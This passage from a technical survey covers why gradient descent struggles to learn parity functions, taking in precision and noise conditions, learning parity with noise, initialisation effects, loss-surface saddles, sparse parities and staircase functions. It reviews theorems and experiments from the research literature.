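For a run of 10,000 steps on 10,000 weights with ρ = 2⁻¹⁶ and δ = 0.01, the second threshold is a batch size of about C × 100 billion examples. The batch of 1,000 in the earlier 30-bit calculation is well below the first threshold, so a specially built network could learn from it despite the noise. These values of ρ are fixed steps on a scale from −1 to 1. Floating-point numbers use finer steps near zero, so the table does not correspond directly to computer number formats.

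Abbe and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient descent that reuses the same m training examples at every step. If ρ < 1/(8m), this form of gradient descent can simulate any learner that works from those m examples. Thirteen bits of precision would be enough for the 1,000 grid images that Abbe and Sandon's ordinary network memorised in their 2018 experiment. So even a full-batch gradient on that training set can carry the information needed to find the parity, and the failure must have had more to do with the network and its starting weights.

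### The memory a parity learner needs

Since the weights serve as memory in these constructions, a small network may have too little memory to learn parities. Abbe and Sandon draw this conclusion from a 2016 theorem by Ran Raz on the memory needed to learn them. If a network's weights have polynomial precision and its number of connections grows more slowly than d²/log d, it cannot learn parities from polynomially many examples. Such a network can still represent them. One unit can add up the bits in S, and a second hidden layer of d units can apply the zigzag from the first section to the total. That takes about 4d connections, including biases. For 1,000 bits, this is about 4,000 connections, while d²/log d is about 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

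This result depends on the precision condition. Polynomial precision means about log d bits per weight, so d²/log d weights hold on the order of d² bits. Gaussian elimination needs about that much memory because it stores up to d equations of d bits each. If each weight could hold d bits, d weights could store the whole system of equations, and limiting the number of connections would barely restrict the learner. A learner can also use far less memory by testing one candidate subset at a time, but there are 2^d candidates.

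Abbe and Sandon show that a specially built network of size d² and depth proportional to log d can learn parities with SGD in polynomial time. Their construction also tolerates polynomial precision, so it is comparable to the lower bound, and the two differ only by a factor of about log d. The lower bound assumes a stream of fresh examples, so the weights must hold everything retained from training. A learner that could reread a stored training set would have another source of information.

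### What a claim of failure has to specify

The theorems support the claim that polynomially many steps of gradient descent cannot be relied on to predict a uniformly random parity of d uniformly random bits better than chance. This applies to any network with polynomially many weights and any starting weights chosen without knowledge of S. It assumes that the gradient entries are clipped to between −1 and 1 and rounded to multiples of some ρ that shrinks no faster than polynomially, and that each step uses a fresh batch much larger than log(d)/ρ². Under these conditions, unfavourable rounding errors could keep gradient descent from learning the parity.

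The conditions on batch size and precision are both necessary. With a batch size of one, Abbe and Sandon's network learns the parity. With ρ = 2^(−d), which takes only d bits to write down, a suitable network can learn the parity at any polynomial batch size.

Noise can also reverse the result for SGD. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* proves that even SGD with one example per step fails on random parities if the noise on the starting weights and gradients is large enough, or if each step updates only a few weights. So a claim about noisy training has to specify how much noise is added and where.

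Even the choice of activation function matters. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues use one with five straight pieces, including a flat middle piece that keeps weights from drifting as rounding errors build up. ReLU units can reproduce this function, but the researchers' construction then requires some weights to stay fixed during training. None of these positive results applies to a standard network with random starting weights and small batches.

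### Parity with wrong labels

With correct labels, parity is hard to learn with methods that rely on averages but easy with Gaussian elimination. If each label is wrong with some fixed probability, such as 10%, parity appears to be hard for every algorithm. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise (LPN).

Elimination fails because it adds equations together, and their errors accumulate. With 10% wrong labels, a single equation has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, and a sum of t equations has a correlation of 0.8^t. For 256 bits, elimination typically combines about 128 equations, which leaves a correlation of about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Another method is to pick d examples at random and repeat until all of them are correct. For 100 bits this succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, which is practical, but for 1,000 bits it succeeds only about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵.

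Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published a better method in 2003 that keeps the sums short. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) describe it in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*. The algorithm divides the d bits into ½·log d blocks. It sorts the equations by their last block and adds pairs that agree there, so that the block cancels to zero, then repeats this with the next block. For 256 bits there are four blocks of 64 bits, and each final equation combines at most 16 of the original ones. Its correlation with the truth is still at least 0.028, so a majority vote over several thousand such equations reveals one bit of the secret. But finding equations that agree on 64 bits takes roughly 2⁶⁴ examples.

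In general, the method needs 2^(O(d/log d)) time and about as many examples. A later variant needs only d^(1+γ) examples, for a small constant γ, but takes 2^(O(d/log log d)) time. In their paper of September 25, 2026, Kothari and colleagues call these two results the state of the art after more than 20 years. Faster methods exist when wrong labels are rare. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) gives a running time of 2^(O(rd)) for an error rate of r.

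The 2003 algorithm also shows that a problem that is hard for SQ algorithms can be solved efficiently by another algorithm, even when some labels are wrong. Suppose S lies within the first k bits, where k = log d · log log d. The algorithm then runs in time 2^(O(k/log k)), which is polynomial in d. But the number of possible parities, 2^k, grows faster than any polynomial in d, so no efficient SQ algorithm can learn them.

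The usual assumption about noisy parities of all d bits, as stated in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), is that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability once d is large. SGD is itself an algorithm, so under this assumption no choice of network, starting weights, batch size or precision could make the problem learnable in polynomial time. Conversely, if someone found an efficient algorithm for this problem, a suitable network could run it through SGD.

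Nobody has proved the assumption, though cryptographers rely on it for secret-key encryption and message authentication, among other uses. The evidence for it is mostly that decades of attempts to refute it have failed. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) say a central open question is whether random LPN problems are hard if worst-case ones are, as is true for the related problem of learning with errors. They make partial progress at low error rates. Even long-standing hardness assumptions can be wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas takes exponential time. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in internet cryptography on December 5 but did not name the affected algorithms, so the announcement is not evidence about LPN either way.

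This kind of hardness can arise even when the labels are correct. Networks of polynomial size can represent every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, but Abbe, Kamath and colleagues point out that under mild cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can learn all of these functions. They add that finding the best weights for a network with two hidden units is NP-hard, even when such a network produced the labels.

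*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple class of this kind. A fixed rule takes a weighted sum of the last d bits of a string and appends a 1 if the sum is at least zero, and a 0 otherwise. The rule is applied many times, and the last bit it appends is the answer. A network can compute the answer with one threshold unit per step, and on the order of d² examples contain enough information to predict it accurately. But if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict the answer from the inputs and answers alone.

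## Why one fixed parity can be hard to learn

The SQ lower bounds and the variance theorem apply to large classes of parities, not to any particular one. The full parity of d bits is a single known function with no hidden subset to find, so these results don't imply that it is hard to learn. Yet Shoshani and Shamir observe that, in practice, the full parity is no easier for gradient methods to learn than parities of fewer bits.

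Any explanation has to refer to the training method, because some methods succeed. Nachum and Yehudayoff showed in 2020 that gradient descent can learn the full parity if every first-layer weight starts at 1. Each hidden unit then receives the sum of the input bits, so training only has to fit a zigzag function of that sum. The explanation therefore has to show why the usual random starting weights don't work as well.

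### Relabelling the inputs

Suppose the first hidden layer is connected to every input and its starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution. Before training, nothing distinguishes input 1 from input 7, so swapping them would not change the probability that training succeeds. Training is therefore as likely to learn the parity of the first k bits as the parity of any other k bits.

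In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) use this symmetry to connect learning one function to learning a class of functions. A method that learns one parity of 15 bits out of 30 must be able to learn all 155 million such parities. These parities are mutually orthogonal, so no single function correlates well with more than a few of them.

Let A be the largest average squared correlation that any one function, scaled to have mean square 1, can have with the relabelled versions of the target. For a parity of k bits, A is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k bits from d. Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider gradient descent on the squared loss with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ added to each weight at each step. They prove that after T steps,

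probability that the loss is at least ε below that of always answering 0 ≤ (ηR/2τ)·√(TA) + A/ε,

where η is the learning rate and R is a cap on the length of the network's gradient for each input. For 50 bits out of 100, A is about 10⁻²⁹. Even with ηR a hundred times τ and a million steps, the first term is below 10⁻⁹, and the second is smaller still for any ε worth having.

The argument weakens when k is small or close to d, because there are few parities of size k. With 30 bits, there are 435 parities of size 28, 30 of size 29 and one of size 30. Relabelling the inputs of the full parity gives the same function, so A is 1 and the bound is useless.

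Symmetry cannot be what makes training fail on the full parity. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that when the starting weights are also symmetric around zero, noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network can weakly approximate a function exactly when the function has a large enough Fourier coefficient on a set of at most C bits or at least d − C bits, for some constant C. The full parity meets this condition. A network with one hidden layer and starting weights of 0, +1 and −1 can do better than chance on it, even though these weights have all the symmetries used in the argument. Greater depth does not enlarge the class of weakly learnable functions. Training did fail on the full parity in experiments with Gaussian starting weights, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà left the reason as an open problem.

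For some other fixed functions, symmetry is enough, even when SGD takes one example at a time. One example is the sum of d entries of +1 or −1, modulo 8. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of an entry throughout the data does not change how well the network learns. A network that learns this sum can therefore also learn the version in which the entries in an unknown subset S have flipped signs. If S has k members and m of them are −1 in a given input, the flipped sum equals the original sum − 2k + 4m. Modulo 8, the term 4m is 0 when m is even and 4 when m is odd, so the network would have learned the parity of S. With noise in the labels, this is a form of learning parity with noise. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that if that problem is hard, SGD from such starting weights cannot learn the sum modulo 8 to low error in polynomial time. This argument does not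 work for the full parity, because flipping signs gives either the same function or its negative.

### What a random hidden unit has in common with parity

Shoshani and Shamir study the open problem for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights. They use the correlation loss, which is minus the average product of the network's output and the parity. It is 0 when the output is always 0, and −1 when the output equals the parity on every input.

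A ReLU unit has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. For the weight from input i to a hidden unit, the slope of the loss is therefore minus the unit's output weight times the average of

parity(x) · xᵢ · (1 if the unit is on, 0 if it is off).

Multiplying a parity by xᵢ removes bit i if the parity includes it and adds it otherwise, so the result is another parity. The gradient for these weights therefore consists of correlations between parities and on/off threshold functions, and its size depends on how large such correlations can be.

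The correlation between a unit's on/off state and the full parity can be fairly large if the unit's weights are equal. With three ±1 bits, weights 1, 1, 1 and no bias, the unit is on when at least two bits are +1. The parity, which is the product of the bits, is +1 for one of those four inputs and −1 for the other three, so the correlation is (1 − 3)/8 = −0.25. With weights 3, 1, 1, the first bit alone decides whether the unit is on, so the correlation is exactly 0.

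Gaussian weights are almost never close to equal. Shoshani and Shamir prove that, averaged over Gaussian weights, the squared correlation between an unbiased threshold unit and a parity of k bits is less than 6·exp(−k/4). Their proof also contains an exact formula for this average, which gives much smaller values for the full parity:

| Bits in the full parity | Equal weights | Gaussian weights, proven bound | Gaussian weights, exact formula |
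|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 101 | 0.04 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 201 | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻³¹ |

The Gaussian columns give the root mean square. A learner would need around 30 billion random examples to detect a correlation of 4 × 10⁻⁶, although there are only 2.1 billion different 31-bit inputs. A batch gradient at the start of training therefore contains practically no usable signal about a 31-bit parity, even though the target is fixed.

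The proof writes the squared correlation as an average over two independent inputs, x and y. For Gaussian weights, the probability that both inputs turn the unit on depends only on their overlap, x·y/d, and can be expanded in powers of it. The j-th power involves at most j different bits. If j is less than k, multiplying the power by the two parities leaves at least one bit of S uncancelled, so the product averages to 0, just as the product of two different parities does. The k-th power is the first that can contribute, and its product with the two parities averages to k!/d^k. For the full parity of 30 bits, this average is about 10⁻¹².

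### From small gradients to a random walk

A small gradient at the start does not guarantee that training will fail. The gradient can be large where a unit has equal weights on the bits of S, and training might move the weights towards such values.

Shoshani and Shamir rule this out for perturbed gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise to every weight at every step, with the same standard deviation, σ, as the starting weights. They compare the real run with an altered one that replaces the gradient by zero whenever its length is at most exp(−k/18). This change is so small compared with the noise that the two runs are nearly indistinguishable. The altered run is a pure random walk until it reaches a point with a larger gradient. A random walk that starts at Gaussian weights still has Gaussian weights at every step, with a larger spread each time. The bound on correlations therefore applies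 at every step, and the walk is very unlikely to reach a point with a larger gradient. It ends at a random network, which has almost no correlation with the parity.

For a network with n hidden units and d ≥ 30, the theorem requires

k ≥ 72 · max{ln(6ndσ), ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))}.

After T steps, the loss is within exp(−k/18) of zero with probability at least 1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·exp(−k/18). This holds for any particular parity of that size, including the full parity, and for sparser parities if k is large enough.

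The condition on k is strict. For the full parity with d + 1 hidden units (enough to represent it), σ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the theorem applies only from about 1,130 bits upwards. At that size, with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss stays within 10⁻²⁷ of zero, except with probability below 10⁻²³.

The theorem gives no guarantee at 30 bits, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw training on random subsets fail. At k = 30, exp(−k/18) is 0.19, so the stated probability falls below zero within four steps for any σ. For 10,000 steps, it stays below zero until k reaches at least 166. The theorem shows that the difficulty grows exponentially with k, but not at what k it becomes noticeable. The exact correlations are a better guide to that, and they are already tiny at 31 bits.

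The argument also depends on the loss. It requires the weights to remain spherically symmetric, meaning that no direction is more likely than another. Under squared loss, the hidden units influence one another's gradients, which may break the symmetry. Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result for squared loss only for a single ReLU unit. Such a unit cannot compute parity, but for even k ≥ 4, some setting of its weights lowers the loss from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8k²). Perturbed gradient descent does not achieve even this small improvement unless the number of steps is exponential in k. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for an extremely broad class of architectures. Their proof does not cover ordinary SGD, whose noise is not spherically symmetric.

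### Starting weights of +1 and −1

Changing only the distribution of the starting weights can make the full parity learnable. In *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2025), Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues initially set each first-layer weight to +1 or −1 with equal probability. These weights contain no information about the target, yet they give each hidden unit a useful correlation with the full parity.

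This is because a unit's weighted sum determines how many input entries differ from the corresponding weights. If m of the d entries differ, the sum is d − 2m. The product of the input entries equals the product of the weights when m is even and its negative when m is odd. For example, with weights +1, −1, +1 and input +1, +1, −1, the weighted sum is −1, so m = 2, and both products are −1. Each unit therefore behaves like the unit with equal weights in the table, except possibly for its sign.

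One step of gradient descent can use this. Suppose we train only the output weights, starting from zero, with the correlation loss. The first step makes each output weight proportional to its unit's correlation with the parity. When all units have the same bias, this correlation is ±Δ, with the sign given by the product of the unit's weights. In the sum over units, these signs make the contributions tend to add up in the direction of the input's parity, while the other terms tend to cancel. With enough units, the output has the correct sign on every input.

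Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that on the order of d⁴ ReLU units are enough for the full parity, or d² if the activation is capped at a constant. The method also works for almost-full parities, which leave out a fixed number, a, of the bits, but the sufficient width rises to about d⁶ for a = 1 or 2 and d⁸ for a = 3 or 4. They also prove that SGD with the hinge loss learns the full parity in polynomial time when it trains both layers.

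The advantage disappears when enough noise is added to the weights. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on each ±1 weight, the positive result for the full parity still holds when s is at most a constant divided by d. Above some fixed value of s, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss stays exponentially close to chance for any polynomial number of steps. The same failure occurs with purely Gaussian weights for every parity with k ≥ d/2. The behavior between the two ranges of s is unproven.

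These negative results rest on gradient alignment, which Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues define as the average squared distance between the population gradient for the true labels and the gradient for labels chosen by coin flips. If the alignment is at most ε throughout a range of Gaussian perturbations of the starting weights, then after T steps with noise τ, the probability of a correct answer is at most ½ + T√ε/(2τ). With ε = 10⁻²⁰, τ = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, this limit is 50.05%. The bound doesn't require a class of alternative targets, so it can apply to the full parity.

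The experiments trained networks in a more ordinary way than the theorems assume. The main network had three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU units, and SGD trained all of them on the hinge loss with batches of 64. Each condition had seven runs, and the researchers rescaled the starting weights so that differences in overall size could not explain the results. With 50 input bits, accuracy on new inputs fell as s increased. The network still learned something at s = 0.1 and 0.2 with 50 bits, but it learned nothing at those values with 100, 150 or 200 bits. The pattern at 50 bits was the same whether SGD received fresh examples or reused a fixed training set. A smaller network with one hidden layer and squared loss behaved similarly, which suggests that the effect is not limited to the correlation loss.

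Other discrete starting weights did not help. Training failed at 50 bits when the weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, where the weighted sum no longer determines m. It also failed when a fifth or more of the weights started at zero. A unit with zero weight on an input bit does not depend on that bit, so it has no correlation with the full parity. If each of 50 weights is zero with probability one fifth, only about one unit in 70,000 has no zero weights.

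For parities of 3 or 5 bits out of 50, the choice between ±1 and Gaussian weights made no significant difference. The main difficulty in these cases is finding the right bits, and weights of equal size on all 50 do not help with that.

### Flat regions without bad local minima

The gradient arguments don't depend on training getting stuck at any particular kind of point. But Abbe and Sandon read the result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues as raising the issue of flat minima, so the loss surface for a single parity is worth examining.

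The tree tensor networks studied by Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues are simple enough to answer this in detail. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. Furman and colleagues prove that for every target such a network can represent, including parity, every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum. They verified the proof by computer.

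The minimum-norm condition is necessary, because Furman and colleagues construct a small network with a bad local minimum that violates it. The condition is also natural for training. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps stays at minimum-norm settings if it starts at one. If the loss includes a penalty on the squared weights, training moves towards such settings at an exponential rate from any start.

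That leaves the flat saddle points described earlier. A simple loss shows how flatness can vary:

L = ½(1 − a₁a₂⋯aₘ)².

The loss reaches its minimum of 0 when the product of the m weights is 1. When all the weights are 0, the slope is zero, but the loss falls if they all increase together. If each weight becomes 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.01 for m = 2 and by about 10⁻¹⁷ for m = 17. Near this point, the loss falls roughly as the m-th power of the distance from it. The order of this saddle is m − 1, so an ordinary saddle (m = 2) has order 1 and the saddle for m = 17 has order 16.

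The order strongly affects how long gradient descent takes to escape. With infinitely small steps, each weight initially grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If every weight starts at 0.01, two weights take about 5 units of time to approach 1, while seventeen take around 10²⁹.

For parity, Furman and colleagues examine the setting in which every entry of every node is ½, so the network gives odd and even equal scores on every input. Each node at the bottom of the tree takes two bits and passes up the same signal whatever their values. As long as one of these nodes remains unchanged, the output does not depend on its two bits and has no correlation with the full parity. The top node must also change, because it gives both answers equal scores. With 32 bits, there are 16 bottom nodes and one top node, so the improvement in the loss depends on a product of at least 17 small changes.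 In general, for d bits, this setting is a saddle of order at least d/2. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true order is d − 2, which they checked numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

This result concerns one point on the loss surface of one kind of model, and it does not show that training passes near that point. Furman and colleagues present flat saddles only as a possible source of hardness. They add that flatness alone may not make optimisation difficult in a noisy run.

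The two accounts are compatible because they describe different properties. The gradient is small at a flat saddle, but an uninformative gradient can be large if the large part is the same for every target. In Shoshani and Shamir's squared-loss result for a single ReLU unit, the gradient for the unit's weights, ignoring the bias, is the weight vector minus a term that depends on the parity. The weight vector term steadily shrinks the weights, so the loss may fall. The parity term is exponentially small for nearly all Gaussian weights, so this shrinking does nothing to fit the target.

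A loss surface can be flat in one region without being flat everywhere. The ±1 and Gaussian starting weights that Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues study can lie on the same loss surface, since the network, loss and target can all be the same. A single step from the ±1 weights can be enough to learn the full parity, but at typical Gaussian weights the slope towards a solution is exponentially small.

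## Sparse parities and staircase functions

Ordinary networks with random initial weights learn parities of k bits when k is small. The useful part of the gradient shrinks exponentially as k grows, but for a fixed k it shrinks only polynomially as the number of input bits, d, grows. Gradient descent can therefore succeed in time polynomial in d, although the exponent may be high.

There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50 and 15,890,700 ways to choose six. A few dozen labelled examples are enough to identify the right six bits, because each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. The search is difficult because a nearly right subset predicts no better than any other wrong one, so a learner that scores one candidate at a time may have to go through most of the list, whose length grows roughly as d^k.

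### Experiments on small problems

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Their one-hidden-layer ReLU networks had 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units. They also tried polynomial activations, single units with a zigzag or sine activation, and PolyNets, which multiply k weighted sums of the inputs. They used batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions and three distributions of starting weights.

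For every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers and ReLU networks with only k hidden units also succeeded, but both needed batches of at least 16.

The number of steps stayed below c·d^(αk), where c and α are small constants that depend on the network. This is notable because the starting weights do not favour functions of few bits. However, success in a fifth of runs is a lenient criterion, and there are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30. On larger inputs, the number of steps grew faster than this power law, so the experiments support polynomial scaling for small problems but provide weaker evidence about large ones.

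In almost all the runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that SGD wanders at random until it happens upon the right subset. Random guessing sometimes succeeds early, and the most likely time for it to succeed is the first attempt, yet none of a million runs finished near the start. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different random batches also took similar times, so the timing depended mainly on the starting weights rather than on chance during training.

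### How the first gradient reveals the relevant bits

For a single ReLU unit with every weight equal to 1 and no bias, trained on the correlation loss, the slope for weight i is minus the correlation between the unit's on/off state and another parity, as with the random hidden units discussed earlier. This parity has k − 1 bits if bit i is in S and k + 1 bits if it isn't. The correlation is stronger with the smaller parity, so the slope is larger for the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

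With five bits and S = {1, 2}, the slope is −0.1875 for the weights on bits 1 and 2 and +0.0625 for the other three. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the first two weights from 1 to 1.1875 and lowers the rest to 0.9375. The unit still can't compute the parity, but its two largest weights are now on the bits that determine it.

The gap between the slopes narrows on larger problems. For four bits out of 51, the slope sizes are about 0.00115 and 0.00007. A batch of ten million examples gives each slope to within roughly 0.0002, which is enough to identify all four bits in one step without testing any of the 249,900 subsets. In general, the gap is of order d^(−(k−1)/2). Sampling error falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size, so finding the bits takes about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Because the method relies on averages, it also works when some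 labels are wrong.

Barak and colleagues turn this into a full proof for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained with SGD on the hinge loss. The required width depends on k and the target error but not on d. The proof requires an even k, an odd d, starting weights of +1 and −1 in a particular symmetric arrangement, and batches of order d^k·log d. In their experiments, training succeeded under much broader conditions, even with Gaussian weights and a batch size of one. Extending the proof to other starting weights would require showing that the relevant Fourier coefficients are not too small, and mathematicians have few tools for that. In practice, Barak and colleagues measured gaps within a small constant factor of the equal-weights case.

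### Progress during the flat stretch

With small batches, the weights drift towards the relevant bits over many steps, and accuracy may not change during this drift. The drift can be calculated exactly for a simplified network. Suppose 100 bits are split into four blocks of 25, with one relevant bit in each block. The network takes a weighted sum of each block, using separate weights for each, and multiplies the four sums. All weights start at 1, and training follows the population gradient of the correlation loss in infinitely small steps.

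Only the four relevant weights have a nonzero gradient. Each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other three, so while they are equal, a weight w grows at the rate w³, and growth starts slowly, as it does near the flat saddle points described earlier. The 24 irrelevant bits in a block add up to an even number, so until w exceeds 2, the relevant bit decides the sign of the block only when the others cancel exactly, and accuracy remains at its initial 50.03%. Reaching w = 2 takes 75% of the time needed for perfect accuracy, and after 94% of that time, accuracy is only 61.5%.

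Barak and colleagues prove that when k is at least 3, the share of training time during which such a network's error is above 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get larger. They also prove that SGD with any batch size learns these block-structured parities in a number of steps polynomial in d for fixed k.

In the ordinary networks, the distance of the weights from their starting values rose during the flat stretch of the loss curve, and it rose differently when the labels were random noise. So the networks were making progress that did not show up in the loss or the accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with random search.

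The length of a plateau also depends on the optimiser. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) rescales each layer's gradient so that training moves equally fast along all the gradient's principal directions. On sparse parity, test accuracy rose much sooner with this method than with plain gradient descent. This plateau differs slightly because the networks had already fitted a fixed training set and were slow only to generalise.

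### Kernel methods and the statistical query bound

Kernel methods can't adapt their features to the relevant bits, because the features are fixed before training. Barak and colleagues state a bound for any method that maps each input to a vector of D fixed features with length at most 1 and combines them using a weight vector of length at most R. If D·R² is below ε² times the number of k-bit subsets, the hinge loss stays above 1 − ε on at least one of the parities, while always answering 0 gives a loss of 1. For six bits out of 50, a method with 1,000 features and R = 12 therefore has a loss above 0.9 on at least one parity. The networks that succeeded with ten hidden units, or with one, must have learned their features.

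The fairer comparison is with SQ algorithms, which also rely on averages but can choose any averages they like. They need on the order of d^k queries to find a k-bit parity if the answers have a constant error. Each hidden unit has d input weights, so one example can contribute to d queries, and the corresponding bound on examples is about d^(k−1). *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that sign SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, matches this bound with a one-hidden-layer network.

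Gradient descent is therefore close to optimal among learners of this kind, but other methods can do far better. With six relevant bits out of 50, d^(k−1) is about 313 million, while Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than 50 correctly labelled examples.

### Width, data, time and luck

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, rewrite the SQ bound as a trade-off between four resources. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps, τ the largest error in any gradient entry, and δ a probability. If

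rT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½ · (number of k-bit subsets),

then for at least one parity, the first T steps are independent of the target with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming worst-case errors. For six bits out of 50, 1,000 weights and errors of 0.1, the first ten steps are independent of the target with probability at least 87%. A learner can escape the bound with a larger network, more steps, more data per gradient, or a lucky start. It can also combine them, for example with about d^(k/2) weights and d^(k/2) examples.

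When hidden units start with sparse weights, a wide enough network is likely to contain some units that by chance cover all the relevant bits and few others. Suppose each unit begins with nonzero weights on only ten of 50 inputs, chosen at random, and the target is a parity of three bits. About one unit in 163 covers all three, so a layer of 1,000 contains around six such units. These units only have to find three bits among ten, and the signal in their gradients is roughly five times as strong as in a unit that sees all 50. For a parity of k bits among d inputs, Edelman and colleagues prove that when each unit starts with s nonzero weights, and s is sufficiently larger than k, a width of order (d/s)^k and about d²·(s/k)^(k−1) examples are enough to identify the relevant bits in a constant number of steps. A smaller s reduces the number of examples needed but requires a wider network.

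In their experiments on fixed training sets, wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. Barak and colleagues had found less benefit from width when training on a constant supply of fresh examples. On parities of three bits out of 40, training time levelled off as the networks grew wider, probably because separate runs took similar amounts of time, so running more copies in parallel seldom produced an unusually fast one. On a small, fixed data set, a few well-placed units are more likely to determine whether training succeeds.

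Edelman and colleagues also tested wide networks with sparse initial weights on 16 tabular classification tasks, where the label may depend irregularly on a few columns. Greater width and sparser initial weights both improved accuracy, and some of the networks beat tuned random forests, which usually do better than neural networks on such data.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, ask how wide a network must be to discover a parity, rather than just represent it. They measure *effective width*, the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden units, so a thousand identical units have an effective width of 1.

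In this model, the learner receives each gradient entry with an error of up to τ and cannot change its first layer if every entry is reported as zero. The effective width needed at the start is then about d^(k−1)·τ², up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. This result ignores differences in the signs of the weights; without that simplification, the proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of d. For three bits out of 50 and a constant error, the required width is on the order of 2,500, while a network given only the three relevant bits needs just a handful of units. Reducing the error to about 1/50 brings the required width down to a constant.

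Accounting for training time requires an extra assumption, that N steps on fresh examples are about equivalent to one gradient averaged over N examples. Then τ² is about 1/N, and width times training time must be at least of order d^(k−1). The assumption is exact only while the weights do not change. Singh and colleagues tested it on three-bit parities with 5 to 11 input bits, where there are at most 165 candidate parities. Effective width summed over all the steps of a run grew roughly as d², as predicted. With ten bits, increasing the width kept shortening the time needed to fit the training data, but beyond a certain point it lengthened the time needed to do well on new inputs, perhaps because the output layer fitted the data before the first layer had found the right bits.

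### Noisy parities in perceptrons and transformers

A network's architecture affects how it responds to extra data. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) with transformers, which process the input as a sequence and use attention to combine its positions. The targets were parities of half the input bits, so they were not sparse, but the inputs were short enough to keep the search manageable, with 12,870 candidate parities for 16 bits and 705,432 for 22.

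With 10,000 training steps and 8,000 examples, both types reliably learned the 16-bit task. Ten times as many examples took the perceptron to 22 bits. The transformer got worse. On 18 bits, its results were as follows:

| Training examples | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

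The transformer memorised the smallest training set but failed to fit the largest, which it needed more steps to learn. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the 18-bit task perfectly from 80,000 examples. More varied data still slowed learning on harder tasks. On 22 bits, the transformer fitted 90.4% of a training set of 24,000 examples but only 77.1% of a set of 240,000, despite taking ten times as many steps on the larger set.

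When some of the labels were wrong, the perceptrons tended to memorise the errors. Noise affected the transformers less, but they failed sooner as the number of bits grew. These differences may not come from the architecture alone, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights, a lower learning rate, and regularisation that the perceptrons lacked.

### Staircase functions

Adding easier terms to a parity can make the whole much easier to learn. Compare the targets

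x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the three bits are hidden among d inputs of +1 or −1. Both depend on the same bits, and any linear method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples for either. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, prove that SGD on a one-hidden-layer network can learn the sum from on the order of d examples, but not the single product.

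The reason is visible in the gradient of one hidden unit. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be its weights on the three relevant bits. In a large network with many inputs each starts very close to zero, and so does the output. Under squared loss, wᵢ then changes at a rate proportional to the average of

target · xᵢ · (slope of the activation at the unit's weighted sum).

For a smooth activation, the slope is roughly a constant, plus a multiple of the weighted sum, plus a multiple of its square.

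In the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each bit makes the next one easier to find. The constant part is enough to move w₁, because x₁ times itself averages 1, so w₁ grows in proportion to the time t. The constant part doesn't move w₂, because the target has no x₂ term. But the weighted sum contains w₁x₁, and x₁x₂ · x₂ · x₁ averages 1, so w₂ grows at a rate proportional to w₁ and reaches a size of order t². The third weight depends on the squared sum, which contains w₁w₂x₁x₂, so w₃ grows at a rate proportional to w₁w₂, which is of order t³, and reaches a size of order t⁴.

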